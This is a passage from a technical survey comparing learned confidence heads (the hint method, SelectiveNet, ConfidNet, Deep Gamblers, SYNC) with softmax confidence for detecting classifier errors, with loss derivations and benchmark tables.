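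A head of this kind can only be as informative as the method it copies. In ConfidNet's tests, Monte Carlo dropout, scored by the entropy of its averaged probabilities, was slightly better than softmax confidence at finding errors on CIFAR-10 (average precision of 46.40 against 45.36) but worse on SVHN (43.87 against 48.18). Klüttermann and colleagues use a different measure of spread on a different kind of model, so these figures do not apply directly to their head. Its 99% correlation with dropout shows that it copies dropout well, but not how many of the detector's errors it would catch.

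A head trained on synthetic data may fail on real data. Klüttermann and colleagues trained another head to predict the detector's AUROC on a whole dataset, which would let a user judge the detector without labels. Its predictions had a rank correlation with the actual AUROC of 0.95 on synthetic data and −0.01 on the real datasets. For a head that predicted the best decision threshold, the correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.60. Heads for properties of a whole dataset were much harder to transfer than heads for single rows, and the researchers suspect that the failed heads had learned regularities of the data simulator.

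## Heads trained together with the classifier

A head attached to a frozen classifier can use only the features the classifier has already learned. If the encoder, the class layers and the head train together, the head's loss also shapes the encoder, and the features can carry information about difficulty that the class labels alone would not require. But that loss can also change the classifier's answers. The two best-known designs let the network reduce its classification loss on hard training examples. The first gives it part of the correct answer but adds a penalty, and the second lets it leave some examples out of the loss.

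### Paying for hints

In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) compare training to an exam in which students may ask for hints but lose a few marks for each one. A sensible student asks only about the questions they expect to get wrong, so asking for fewer hints indicates greater confidence.

Before computing the training loss, the method uses the head's score $s$ to mix the class probabilities with the correct answer:

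$$p'_k = s\,p_k + (1-s)\,y_k$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. At $s = 1$ the classifier has to rely on its own probabilities, and at $s = 0$ it receives the whole answer. A penalty of $-\lambda \ln s$ charges for the hint. The mixed probability of the correct class is $s\,p_y + 1 - s$, so the loss on one example is

$$L = -\ln\big(1 - s(1-p_y)\big) - \lambda \ln s$$

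This loss needs only the ordinary class labels, with no separate correctness target. At inference there is no label to mix in, so the classifier predicts from $p$ alone and $s$ serves only as a confidence score, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains.

To find the best $s$ for one example, set the derivative of $L$ with respect to $s$ to zero:

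$$\frac{1-p_y}{1-s(1-p_y)} = \frac{\lambda}{s} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s^* = \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p_y)}$$

If this exceeds 1, the best value is 1, which happens once $p_y$ reaches $1/(1+\lambda)$. The table gives $s^*$ for three values of $\lambda$.

| True class probability $p_y$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
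| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

Substituting $s^*$ into the mixture gives $p'_y = 1/(1+\lambda)$ for every example below the cap. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is therefore lowest when the hint is just large enough to raise the correct class's probability to 0.91, however low it started.

In practice, the head must again give one score to all inputs with similar features. In the earlier group of images, the classifier gives 0.9 to its answer and 0.1 to one alternative, and is right 60% of the time. Minimizing the average loss over this group gives a score of about 0.20 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 0.78 with $\lambda = 1$, neither of which matches the accuracy of 0.60. The score should still fall as the classifier's answers get worse, but its value depends on how heavily $\lambda$ penalizes hints.

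### Why the hints stop working, and the repairs

DeVries and Taylor found that the plain method often breaks down during training, with $s$ drifting to 1 for every example. When $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula makes 1 the best score for any example whose true class probability exceeds 0.91. A large network eventually passes that threshold on nearly all of its training data, and a head that always outputs 1 then has the lowest possible penalty. The training loss doesn't include new images that the classifier gets wrong, so nothing stops the head from giving them a score of 1 too.

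The main fix is a budget $\beta$ for the penalty $-\ln s$. After each weight update, the training procedure raises $\lambda$ if the penalty is above the budget, so that hints add more to the loss, and lowers $\lambda$ if the penalty is below it. DeVries and Taylor used $\beta = 0.3$, which corresponds to a typical score of $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74. If every training example had a true class probability of 0.99, $\lambda$ would have to fall to about 0.0075 before the score that minimizes the loss came down to 0.74. Their results changed little for budgets between 0.1 and 1.0.

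A budget fixes the total amount of hinting, regardless of how many examples are hard. If the easy examples all score 1 and a tenth of the data is hard, a budget of 0.3 leaves a penalty of 3 for each hard example, which allows a score of 0.05. If three tenths of the data are hard, the penalty for each is 1 and the score is 0.37. DeVries and Taylor saw this effect on a toy problem with 500 points in the plane. When they added noise to the data and kept the budget fixed, the lowest confidence scores rose. They suggest a larger budget for noisier data.

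Hints also weaken the classifier's own training. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient that raises the correct class's score has magnitude $1 - p_y$. With the best possible hint, the magnitude is only $\lambda p_y$. For an example with $p_y = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, it drops from 0.99 to 0.001, so the classifier learns almost nothing from its hardest examples. DeVries and Taylor describe the network as lazily taking free labels instead of learning complex boundaries between classes. They therefore give hints on a random half of the examples, for instance by applying the mixing formula to only half of each batch. Each hard example then has a 50% chance of training the classifier at full strength.

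The hint method's remaining problem is a shortage of training errors, which also affects heads trained on a frozen classifier. When a network classifies all of its training images correctly, the method starts to assign low confidence to images that should be easy. The budget probably contributes to this, because it keeps lowering the penalty for hints until the head uses them on some images. DeVries and Taylor keep the classifier making errors during training by making the images harder, using random crops, random flips and Cutout, which masks out random regions.

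### What the hint method detects

DeVries and Taylor tested the scores on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognizing inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. They trained networks on SVHN's house-number digits or on CIFAR-10, then mixed the test images with foreign ones, such as photographs from the 200-class TinyImageNet dataset. The false positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of foreign images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

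The table gives this rate for TinyImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, along with the classification error of the networks trained without and with a head. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Training data and network | False positives, softmax | False positives, head | Error without head | Error with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, DenseNet | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.89 | 2.77 |
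| SVHN, WideResNet | 10.6 | 1.5 | 2.77 | 2.66 |
| SVHN, VGG-13 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 3.05 | 2.98 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 44.9 | 33.8 | 4.17 | 4.39 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 41.0 | 26.6 | 3.25 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 43.8 | 18.4 | 5.28 | 5.44 |

The confidence head accepted fewer out-of-distribution photographs than softmax confidence in every comparison. It raised accuracy slightly on SVHN and lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10. But it did much worse on images of pure Gaussian noise, which should be easy to reject. With VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10, DeVries and Taylor report that the false positive rate on these images rose from 31% with softmax confidence to 84% with the head.

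They also compared the head with ODIN, a detector that divides the class scores by a large temperature and nudges each image towards its predicted class before scoring it. For a fair comparison, they nudged images for the head too, in the direction that raises $s$, because this raises $s$ more for familiar images than for foreign ones. The head then outperformed ODIN in five of six settings. The exception was DenseNet on CIFAR-10, where ODIN let through 7.8% of the foreign images and the head let through 16.2%. For both methods, they chose the size of the nudge using some foreign images from the test collections.

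None of these figures measures how well the head finds the classifier's own mistakes on familiar images. A score can separate house numbers from photographs and still not show when the classifier has misread a 3 as a 9. DeVries and Taylor plotted how well the scores separate right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10, but they used the plots to choose a threshold for detecting foreign images. With thresholds chosen this way, the head's average error in telling familiar from foreign images was 12.7% for DenseNet, against 11.8% for softmax confidence. The head still had the lower error on the other two networks.

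The foreign images were also a weak test. *CSI* (2020) found that the standard resized versions of LSUN (pictures of scenes) and ImageNet contain artificial noise from faulty image processing, and that simple pixel statistics can detect these images. The noise can't fully explain the head's success, because the head also beat softmax confidence on cropped images. On SVHN with DenseNet, it cut false positives on cropped TinyImageNet images from 12.9% to 3.1%.

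In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) left out the faulty collections and retested the method on harder ones. The near images, such as CIFAR-100 photographs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, resemble the training data. The far images include textures and, for the CIFAR classifiers, digits. AUROC here is the percent chance that a familiar image scores higher than a foreign one.

| Training data | Near, softmax | Near, head | Far, softmax | Far, head | Accuracy without head | Accuracy with head |
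|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 71.6 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3 | 79.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0 | 70.7 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 76.2 | 75.6 |

The head kept its advantage on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it was about nine points worse than softmax confidence. DeVries and Taylor had developed the method on two datasets with ten classes each, and it doesn't seem to carry over to classifiers with many more classes. Accuracy was also slightly lower with the head in all four cases.

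### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, start from a different goal. The designer decides in advance what share of inputs the system must answer, and the network trains to make as few errors as possible on that share. Three heads sit on one encoder:

- The prediction head outputs the class probabilities.
- The selection head outputs a score $s$, and the system answers if it is high enough.
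- The auxiliary head learns the same classification task as the prediction head and plays no part once training is over.

In the image experiments, the encoder is a VGG-16 network and the selection head has one hidden layer of 512 units. If $\ell_i$ is the prediction head's loss on example $i$, $\bar s$ the average selection score and $q$ the target coverage, the selective loss is

$$L_{\text{sel}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i s_i} + 32\,\max(0,\; q-\bar s)^2$$

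The training loss has two terms. The first is the average loss on accepted examples, weighted by their scores. The second is a penalty that applies when coverage, the fraction of examples accepted, falls below a target. Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. Accepting all four gives an average of 0.6, and rejecting the last lowers it to 0.13. With a target coverage of 75%, the rejection adds no penalty. With a target of 100%, it adds a penalty of $32 \times 0.25^2 = 2$, which is more than the reduction in average loss, so accepting all four gives the lower total.

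Let $R$ be the current value of the first term. Raising $s_i$ lowers that term if $\ell_i$ is below $R$ and increases it if $\ell_i$ is above $R$. When the average coverage $\bar s$ is below the target $q$, the penalty raises this cut-off from $R$ to $R + 64\,\bar s\,(q - \bar s)$. With a target of 0.80 and an average of 0.78, the network will accept examples with losses up to about $R + 1$. The selection head therefore learns to accept or reject examples by their loss relative to the others.

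The scores also determine what the prediction head learns, because an example with a score near 0 contributes almost nothing to its loss. This is meant to fit the network to the inputs it will answer. Early in training, however, the encoder has no useful features, and the examples with the lowest losses may have them by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the network would then overfit to the wrong part of the training set. The auxiliary head prevents this because its loss counts every example equally. The full training loss is half the selective loss plus half the auxiliary loss, so the encoder always has to represent the rejected examples too.

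The penalty controls coverage only on the training data. A CIFAR-10 network with a target of 70% answered 77% of the test images at the default threshold of 0.5, and one with a target of 95% answered 91%. Resetting the threshold on new images corrects this mismatch. These images need no labels because coverage depends only on the scores. With 5,000 of them, the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use puts the true coverage within two percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

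After this adjustment, SelectiveNet made fewer errors than softmax confidence in nearly every comparison. On CIFAR-10, its selective risk at 80% coverage was 0.86%, against 1.05% for softmax confidence. At 70% coverage it was 0.32% against 0.42%, a difference of about seven errors among 7,000 accepted images. On a set of cat and dog photographs, the risk at 80% coverage was 0.35% against 0.68%. On SVHN at 95% coverage, the two methods did not differ.

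Each target coverage required its own network, but matching the network to the coverage helped only slightly. A CIFAR-10 network trained for 90% coverage had a risk of 0.79% when its threshold was set for 80%, a little better than the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%. Matching mattered more when the two coverages were further apart. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 90% had a risk of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the one trained for 70%.

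### Better selection or a better classifier

Geifman and El-Yaniv took the softmax confidence from a separate, ordinary classifier, as did DeVries and Taylor. In both comparisons, the two scores apply to different sets of answers, so part of the gain could come from a change in the classifier. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) concludes that methods such as SelectiveNet perform well mainly because their classifiers generalize better, and that their selection mechanisms contribute little.

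The cleaner test is to train SelectiveNet, ignore its selection head and rank the same answers by the prediction head's softmax confidence. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three image datasets, including Stanford Cars, in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*. The table shows the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Coverage | CIFAR-100, head | CIFAR-100, softmax | ImageNet-100, head | ImageNet-100, softmax | Cars, head | Cars, softmax |
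|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22.06 | 22.06 | 21.07 | 21.07 | 40.01 | 40.01 |
| 80% | 14.41 | 12.25 | 11.42 | 11.25 | 28.43 | 28.35 |
| 50% | 10.38 | 4.18 | 5.51 | 4.51 | 15.53 | 15.43 |
| 10% | 9.00 | 1.10 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 6.03 | 6.03 |

On CIFAR-100, rejecting the answers that SelectiveNet's head scores lowest reduces the error rate at first, but rejecting more barely helps. Among the tenth of answers the head scores highest, 9% are still wrong, compared with about 1% when the same network's softmax confidence is used instead. The classifier itself improved slightly. On ImageNet-100, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 21.07% at full coverage, against 21.80% for an ordinary network, although the SelectiveNet figure varied by 0.67 points between runs.

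Mishra and colleagues blame the selective loss. It sorts examples by their training loss, and when training accuracy approaches 100%, nearly all of those losses are close to zero, so $\ell_i - R$ is tiny and the selection head receives almost no signal. This is much the same failure as the hint method's drift to 1. The selective loss also does little to train the head to rank the accepted examples among themselves, since they can all have scores near 1, and selection at low coverage depends on that ranking.

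Their repair, SYNC, adds a term that pulls the selection score towards a power of the softmax confidence:

$$\mu\,\big(s - (\max_k p_k)^\gamma\big)^2$$

where $\mu$ sets the weight of the term. On CIFAR-100 this lowered the head's error at 50% coverage from 10.38% to 3.96%, with $\gamma = 0.5$. The result is sensitive to $\gamma$. At 60% coverage, the head's error was about 6% with $\gamma = 0.5$ and 13% with $\gamma = 2.5$.

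On ImageNet-100, a head that imitates softmax confidence did better than softmax confidence itself. At 50% coverage, its error was 3.25%, against 5.60% for softmax confidence on the same network. Part of that gap arises because softmax confidence did worse on this network than on plain SelectiveNet, where its error was 4.51%. The new loss term also sends gradients into the prediction head, so it can alter both scores.

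Heads trained jointly with the classifier can also rank answers worse than softmax confidence does. Deep Gamblers, for example, gives the classifier one extra output for abstaining. When Mishra and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-100, the error at 50% coverage was 18.9% with answers ranked by that output and 6.2% with the same answers ranked by softmax confidence.

### Joint and later training compared

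Joint training changes the features. Geifman and El-Yaniv projected the features of CIFAR-10 images onto a plane, using a SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage and an ordinary network. In the ordinary network, low-confidence images still formed fairly distinct groups by class. In SelectiveNet, rejected images from different classes, such as airplanes, ships and birds, overlapped, and most lay in one central cluster. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that the network reserves its capacity for images it will classify, and that the cluster makes rejection easier. A projection from 512 dimensions to two can mislead, but this pattern is consistent with what the loss rewards.

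Giving the classifier less training on the inputs it rejects does no harm if they all go to a person. It can lead to more errors if someone later lowers the threshold to answer more of them. The CIFAR-10 network trained for 70% coverage had a risk of 2.65% when used at 90% coverage, against 2.43% for the network trained for 90%. This increase in risk is modest, possibly because of the auxiliary head.

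Training the head afterwards avoids this risk because the classifier stays fixed, so any difference between the head and softmax confidence must come from the scores. A later head can also use held-out data, whereas in the basic joint designs the head learns from the classifier's own training set, where errors become scarce as the classifier fits it. A later head can't recover a distinction that the frozen features have lost unless it gets its own copy of the encoder, as in ConfidNet.

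Direct comparisons of the two approaches don't show a clear winner. In one set of results from *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, the error rates at a target coverage of 90% were 11.4% for SelectiveNet, 11.0% for ConfidNet and 10.3% for the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier. At 85% the order changed, with SelectiveNet at 8.1%, softmax at 9.2% and ConfidNet at 10.8%. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.4 points, so most of these gaps could be chance.

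## Whether a head ranks errors better than the softmax score

The best-known confidence heads all beat softmax confidence in most of the tests in the papers that introduced them, but independent comparisons have mostly found no such general advantage. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests often measure different things. The ConfidNet paper tests whether a head ranks the answers of one fixed classifier better than the classifier's own softmax confidence does. The later benchmarks mostly test whether a system with a head lets through fewer errors than the best system without one.

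### Why the early results could not be compared

When Jaeger and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022, four groups of researchers were working on the same problem with different tests. ConfidNet came from misclassification detection, where the usual test is how well a score separates right from wrong answers on ordinary test images. The hint method came from out-of-distribution detection, and Deep Gamblers, whose network has an extra output for abstaining, came from selective classification. The fourth group studied predictive uncertainty and used measures that need the full set of class probabilities, so they can't be applied to a head with a single output. Because the groups used different tests, nobody had compared ConfidNet, the hint method and Deep Gamblers, although they are closely related.

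Jaeger and colleagues object most strongly to the out-of-distribution tests. The stated aim of work in that area is to catch a classifier's failures, but the tests measure how well a score detects unusual images. Suppose a classifier tells apes from bears and correctly labels an ape of a species missing from its training data. If the test counts that image as an outlier, the score has to reject a correct answer to do well. If the classifier mistakes a familiar bear for an ape, the score does well on the same test by accepting the mistake.

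Their own benchmark uses one criterion throughout, which is whether the classifier was right. It covers six image collections: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad classes) and CAMELYON (microscope images of tissue, with or without tumour). Each score faced ordinary test images and some of these changes:

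- **Corruption:** 15 kinds of damage to the image, such as noise, each at five strengths.
- **Sub-class shift:** familiar classes with unfamiliar members, like the new species of ape.
- **New classes:** images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, so that every answer is wrong.

When testing on new classes, the researchers left out the classifier's mistakes on familiar images so they could see more clearly how well a score rejects images from the new classes. They used AURC as the main measure because it reflects both the classifier's errors and the quality of the ranking. All the methods used the same network design on each dataset, though some trained it differently.

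### What the benchmark found

The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. The second column of figures is for the softmax confidence averaged over 50 runs with dropout on.

| Test | Softmax, one run | Softmax, 50 dropout runs | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers, abstention output | Hint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| iWildCam, sub-class shift | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
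| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CAMELYON, sub-class shift | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 | 282 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100, sub-class shift | 230 | 217 | 232 | 376 | 241 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from TinyImageNet | 321 | 318 | 285 | 291 | 338 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
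| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 7.27 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that none of the methods from the literature beats softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. The learned scores did best on small, familiar datasets such as CIFAR-10 and did badly on iWildCam. The hint method had a lower AURC than single-run softmax in only 4 of the benchmark's 23 tests. Deep Gamblers' abstention output had a lower AURC than softmax in 11, but 8 of those involved new classes.

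ConfidNet beat single-run softmax in 10 tests, lost in 12 and tied in one, a more even record than the conclusion suggests. On CAMELYON it halved the AURC. The 50-run average, counted in the summary as another softmax baseline, did better than ConfidNet on the ordinary test images of every dataset except CAMELYON. But it requires 50 runs of the classifier for each input, whereas a head adds very little computation to one run. Someone limited to one run would have had reason to choose ConfidNet on CIFAR-10 and CAMELYON, and good reason to avoid it on iWildCam.

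The failure on iWildCam has no obvious cause. ConfidNet trained on it for only five passes through the data, plus three of fine-tuning, compared with 200 and 20 on CIFAR-10, but it did very well on CAMELYON with even less training, three passes and one of fine-tuning.

Poor reimplementations of the original methods could also have produced these results, so Jaeger and colleagues checked their versions against the published ones. Their Deep Gamblers network had an error rate of 0.54% at 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.66% in the original. They changed the learning-rate schedule for the hint method, which made it slightly worse on one pair of datasets and better on the rest. For ConfidNet, they kept the final version of the head instead of the one that did best on validation images, because selecting with only 1,000 such images was very unstable and gave worse results.

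The benchmark also included a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, but not with any of the three learned scores. With this network, the AURC of softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 fell from 70.2 to 14.2, a far larger improvement than any head achieved. Most of this improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 75.1% to 91.6%. The results therefore do not show whether a head would improve on softmax confidence in a large pretrained network.

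### A better ranking on a less accurate network

ConfidNet did worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-100, but the two scores were applied to different networks' answers. For each method, Jaeger and colleagues used validation data to decide whether to train the network with dropout. Softmax confidence was tested on a network trained without dropout, which was 75.1% accurate, and ConfidNet on one trained with dropout, which was 73.3% accurate.

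In the same work, a separate experiment on rounding errors gives softmax results for networks that match ConfidNet's in accuracy. The next table compares these with ConfidNet's results. For BREEDS, the networks in the main results already match in accuracy. AUROC and accuracy are percentages, and AURC is again multiplied by 1,000.

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet | AURC, softmax | AURC, ConfidNet |
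|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 76.0 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 143 |
| BREEDS | 92.7 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 8.19 | 8.30 |
| CAMELYON | 94.0 | 89.2 | 95.6 | 10.1 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 87.3 | 88.9 | 77.4 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 5.62 | 5.32 |
| SVHN | 96.1 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 4.85 | 4.81 |

At equal accuracy, ConfidNet ranked answers about as well as softmax confidence, or better, on every dataset except iWildCam. Its half-point AUROC gain on CIFAR-10 is close to what Corbière and colleagues reported. Their result seems to hold when both scores apply to one frozen classifier, as in their comparison. It does not extend to all datasets, and it does not show that adding a head is better than switching to a more accurate network.

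A formula from Traub and colleagues shows how accuracy and ranking trade off. AUGRC, their alternative to AURC, depends only on the classifier's accuracy $A$ and the score's AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,A\,(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-A)^2$$

The first term is the cost of ranking errors above right answers, and a perfect ranking reduces it to zero. The second is the cost of the errors themselves, which remains even with a perfect ranking. For the two networks on CIFAR-100, again multiplying by 1,000:

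| | Ranking term | Error term | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 75.1% accurate, AUROC 87.4% | 23.6 | 31.0 | 54.6 |
| ConfidNet, 73.3% accurate, AUROC 88.9% | 21.7 | 35.6 | 57.4 |

ConfidNet gained 1.9 by ranking errors better but lost 4.6 by making more of them. To offset that loss on the less accurate network, it would have needed an AUROC of about 90.3%. A head therefore has to rank much better than softmax confidence to make up for losing even two points of accuracy.

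When Traub and colleagues rescored the whole benchmark with AUGRC, still no method consistently beat softmax confidence. But some learned scores moved up in the rankings. On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers' abstention output rose from eighth to third among 13 scores, and ConfidNet rose from ninth to sixth.

A handful of errors with very high confidence caused Deep Gamblers' rise, because AURC weights such errors heavily. The network made 446 mistakes on the test set, and four of them caused the first peaks in its risk-coverage curve. Those four images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so a score may have ranked lower for assigning high confidence to an answer that was arguably right.

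### Tests on medical images and tables

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six image collections, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. They kept the classifier fixed wherever possible and trained every network with dropout, even when the score did not use it, because dropout can change which mistakes a network makes. They measured AUROC and the share of errors each score misses when its threshold rejects 20% of correct predictions.

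None of the scores, including ConfidNet, consistently outperformed softmax confidence. This result is stronger evidence against a general advantage than the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, because a difference in accuracy cannot explain it. AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, so the scores found some errors, but they missed many at the chosen threshold.

Bernhardt and colleagues tested ConfidNet without its final stage, in which a copy of the encoder trains together with the head. They repeated the experiments with two other network designs, but left out ConfidNet because of the computation required. The ultrasound collection has only 780 images, a fifth of them for testing. The classifier was 74% accurate on it, which leaves only about 41 errors for comparing the scores.

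*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* tests 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. To make results comparable across easy and hard tasks, the paper divides a system's error rate on the inputs it answers by the error rate of always guessing the most common class on those inputs. Plain softmax confidence and the average softmax confidence of several networks had the lowest ratios. On tasks with more than two classes, the ratio for plain softmax fell from 0.197 at 99% coverage to 0.127 at 70%.

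Two of the weakest methods train a separate model to judge the classifier. REG predicts the classifier's loss by squared error, and SELE learns a ranking from a loss that approximates the area under the risk-coverage curve. Rejecting more inputs usually lowers the error rate among the rest, though *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that it need not. Relative to the simple guess, SELE improved only from 0.252 to 0.217 as coverage fell from 99% to 70%, and REG stayed at 0.256.

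Part of this gap comes from the classifiers, because REG and SELE both reserve half of the training data for the score and train the classifier on the other half. That probably explains much of their higher error at 99% coverage, where selection hardly matters. The smaller training set doesn't explain why REG gained nothing from rejecting more inputs, which suggests that its score ranks errors poorly.

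Softmax confidence did not clearly win either, since between 8 and 14 of the 18 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best at each coverage. Results also differed widely between datasets, so a designer with enough labelled data would do better to test a head on the actual task than to rely on a ranking averaged across datasets.

A low error rate can also hide which inputs a system rejects. On seven two-class datasets where at most a quarter of the examples belonged to the rarer class, most methods rejected that class disproportionately. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of the accepted inputs was 0.375 times its usual share with SelectiveNet and 0.413 times with Deep Gamblers. Two methods designed to avoid this kept the share close to normal. In a medical test where disease is the rarer class, a system could look accurate largely because it disproportionately rejects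 patients who have the disease.

### Whether the gain belongs to the head or the classifier

*Towards Better Selective Classification* credits SelectiveNet's success mainly to its classifier, and recommends keeping the special training loss but replacing the learned score with softmax confidence. Because a network with an abstention output may overfit the easy examples, it also proposes adding to the loss the average entropy of the class probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread over the classes.

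Mishra and colleagues' later results on SelectiveNet supported replacing the learned score. Traub and colleagues' rescored benchmark allows a similar check on Deep Gamblers. The table gives AUGRC multiplied by 1,000 for an ordinary network's softmax confidence, Deep Gamblers' abstention output, and the entropy of the class probabilities from networks trained with the Deep Gamblers loss.

| Dataset | Ordinary network, softmax | Deep Gamblers, abstention output | Deep Gamblers, entropy |
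|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | 6.86 | 9.39 | 6.33 |
| CAMELYON | 8.13 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 | 64.3 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93 | 4.40 | 4.09 |
| SVHN | 3.44 | 4.09 | 3.41 |

The entropy did better than the abstention output on four datasets and equally well on CAMELYON. It also beat the ordinary network's softmax confidence on all but CIFAR-100. On BREEDS, the abstention output did worse than the ordinary network's softmax confidence, even though the Deep Gamblers training loss helped. The comparison between the two scores isn't exact, because Traub and colleagues made a separate choice for each score of the setting that controls how readily the network abstains, so the two Deep Gamblers columns can come from different networks.

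A better classifier cannot explain ConfidNet's gain on CAMELYON, because ConfidNet leaves the classifier's answers alone.

### When the features hold more than the class scores

In principle, a head should never lose to softmax confidence. The best possible score based on the features $z$ is the chance that the answer is right given those features:

$$\eta(z) = P(c = 1 \mid z)$$

No function of $z$ has a higher AUROC than $\eta$. Softmax confidence is a function of $z$, so a head that learned $\eta$ exactly would do at least as well. When a head on a frozen classifier ranks errors worse than softmax confidence does, it has failed to learn a ranking that its input makes possible, perhaps because it was trained on too few errors or because those errors were unlike the ones on new data. Softmax confidence avoids this risk because it needs no extra training.

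How much a head can improve on the softmax score depends on what information the classifier discards when it computes that score from the features. Suppose the last layer computes each of ten class scores as a weighted sum of 512 features. Adding the same constant to all ten scores doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the probabilities depend only on nine differences between scores. The features can therefore vary in at least 503 independent directions without changing any probability, and a head can use that variation.

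Softmax confidence also discards information because it keeps only the largest probability. An input with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 on two classes gets the same confidence as one with 0.6 on one class and 0.4 spread over nine others. The first might be a photograph of a dog that could belong to either of two similar breeds, and the second a badly damaged photograph, and their chances of error could be quite different. With 1,000 classes and 512 features, the class scores may preserve all the information in the features, and a head's only advantage would then be that it can use all of that information.

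Discarded information helps only if it predicts errors. Blur is a plausible example, since it makes an answer less reliable without pointing to any particular class. Suppose a classifier gives 200 images the same softmax confidence of 0.9, and is right on 95 of the 100 sharp ones and 75 of the 100 blurred ones. Softmax confidence has an AUROC of 0.50 on these images, because all its scores are equal. A head that only recognized blur would have an AUROC of 0.70. If the classifier already lowered its confidence for blurred images by the right amount, the head would add nothing.

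CAMELYON may be a real case of a head ranking errors better than the softmax score. It has two classes, so softmax confidence and entropy always rank inputs in the same order, and both had an AURC of 10.1 in the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues. Any other formula that treats the two classes alike and falls as their probabilities become more even would give the same ranking. ConfidNet reached a better AURC of 5.04 on a network of the same accuracy, so it must have used something other than how even the probabilities were.

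A head that ranks errors better than the softmax score may be using information in the features that the class scores lack. But it might also have learned that some predicted classes are less reliable than others at the same confidence, which it could have learned from the class probabilities alone. Training a second head on only the class scores could separate these explanations. If the second head ranked errors as well as the first, the features would have added nothing.

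Using a classifier's features does not always improve the ranking of errors. Bernhardt and colleagues found that Trust Score, which compares distances between inputs in feature space, did much worse than softmax confidence on kidney-cell images and chest X-rays. These two datasets had more overlap between classes in feature space than the others studied. Trust Score is a fixed rule that is not trained on errors, but a confidence head could have the same problem, because right and wrong answers may lie close together in the features it uses.

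More recent work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, also used information from outside the class scores. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) introduced ORCA, a method that trains no confidence head. A language model lists visual attributes of each class, such as a camel's humps and shaggy coat, and CLIP scores the image against all of them. Confidence is high if the highest-scoring attributes all belong to one class and low if they come from several.

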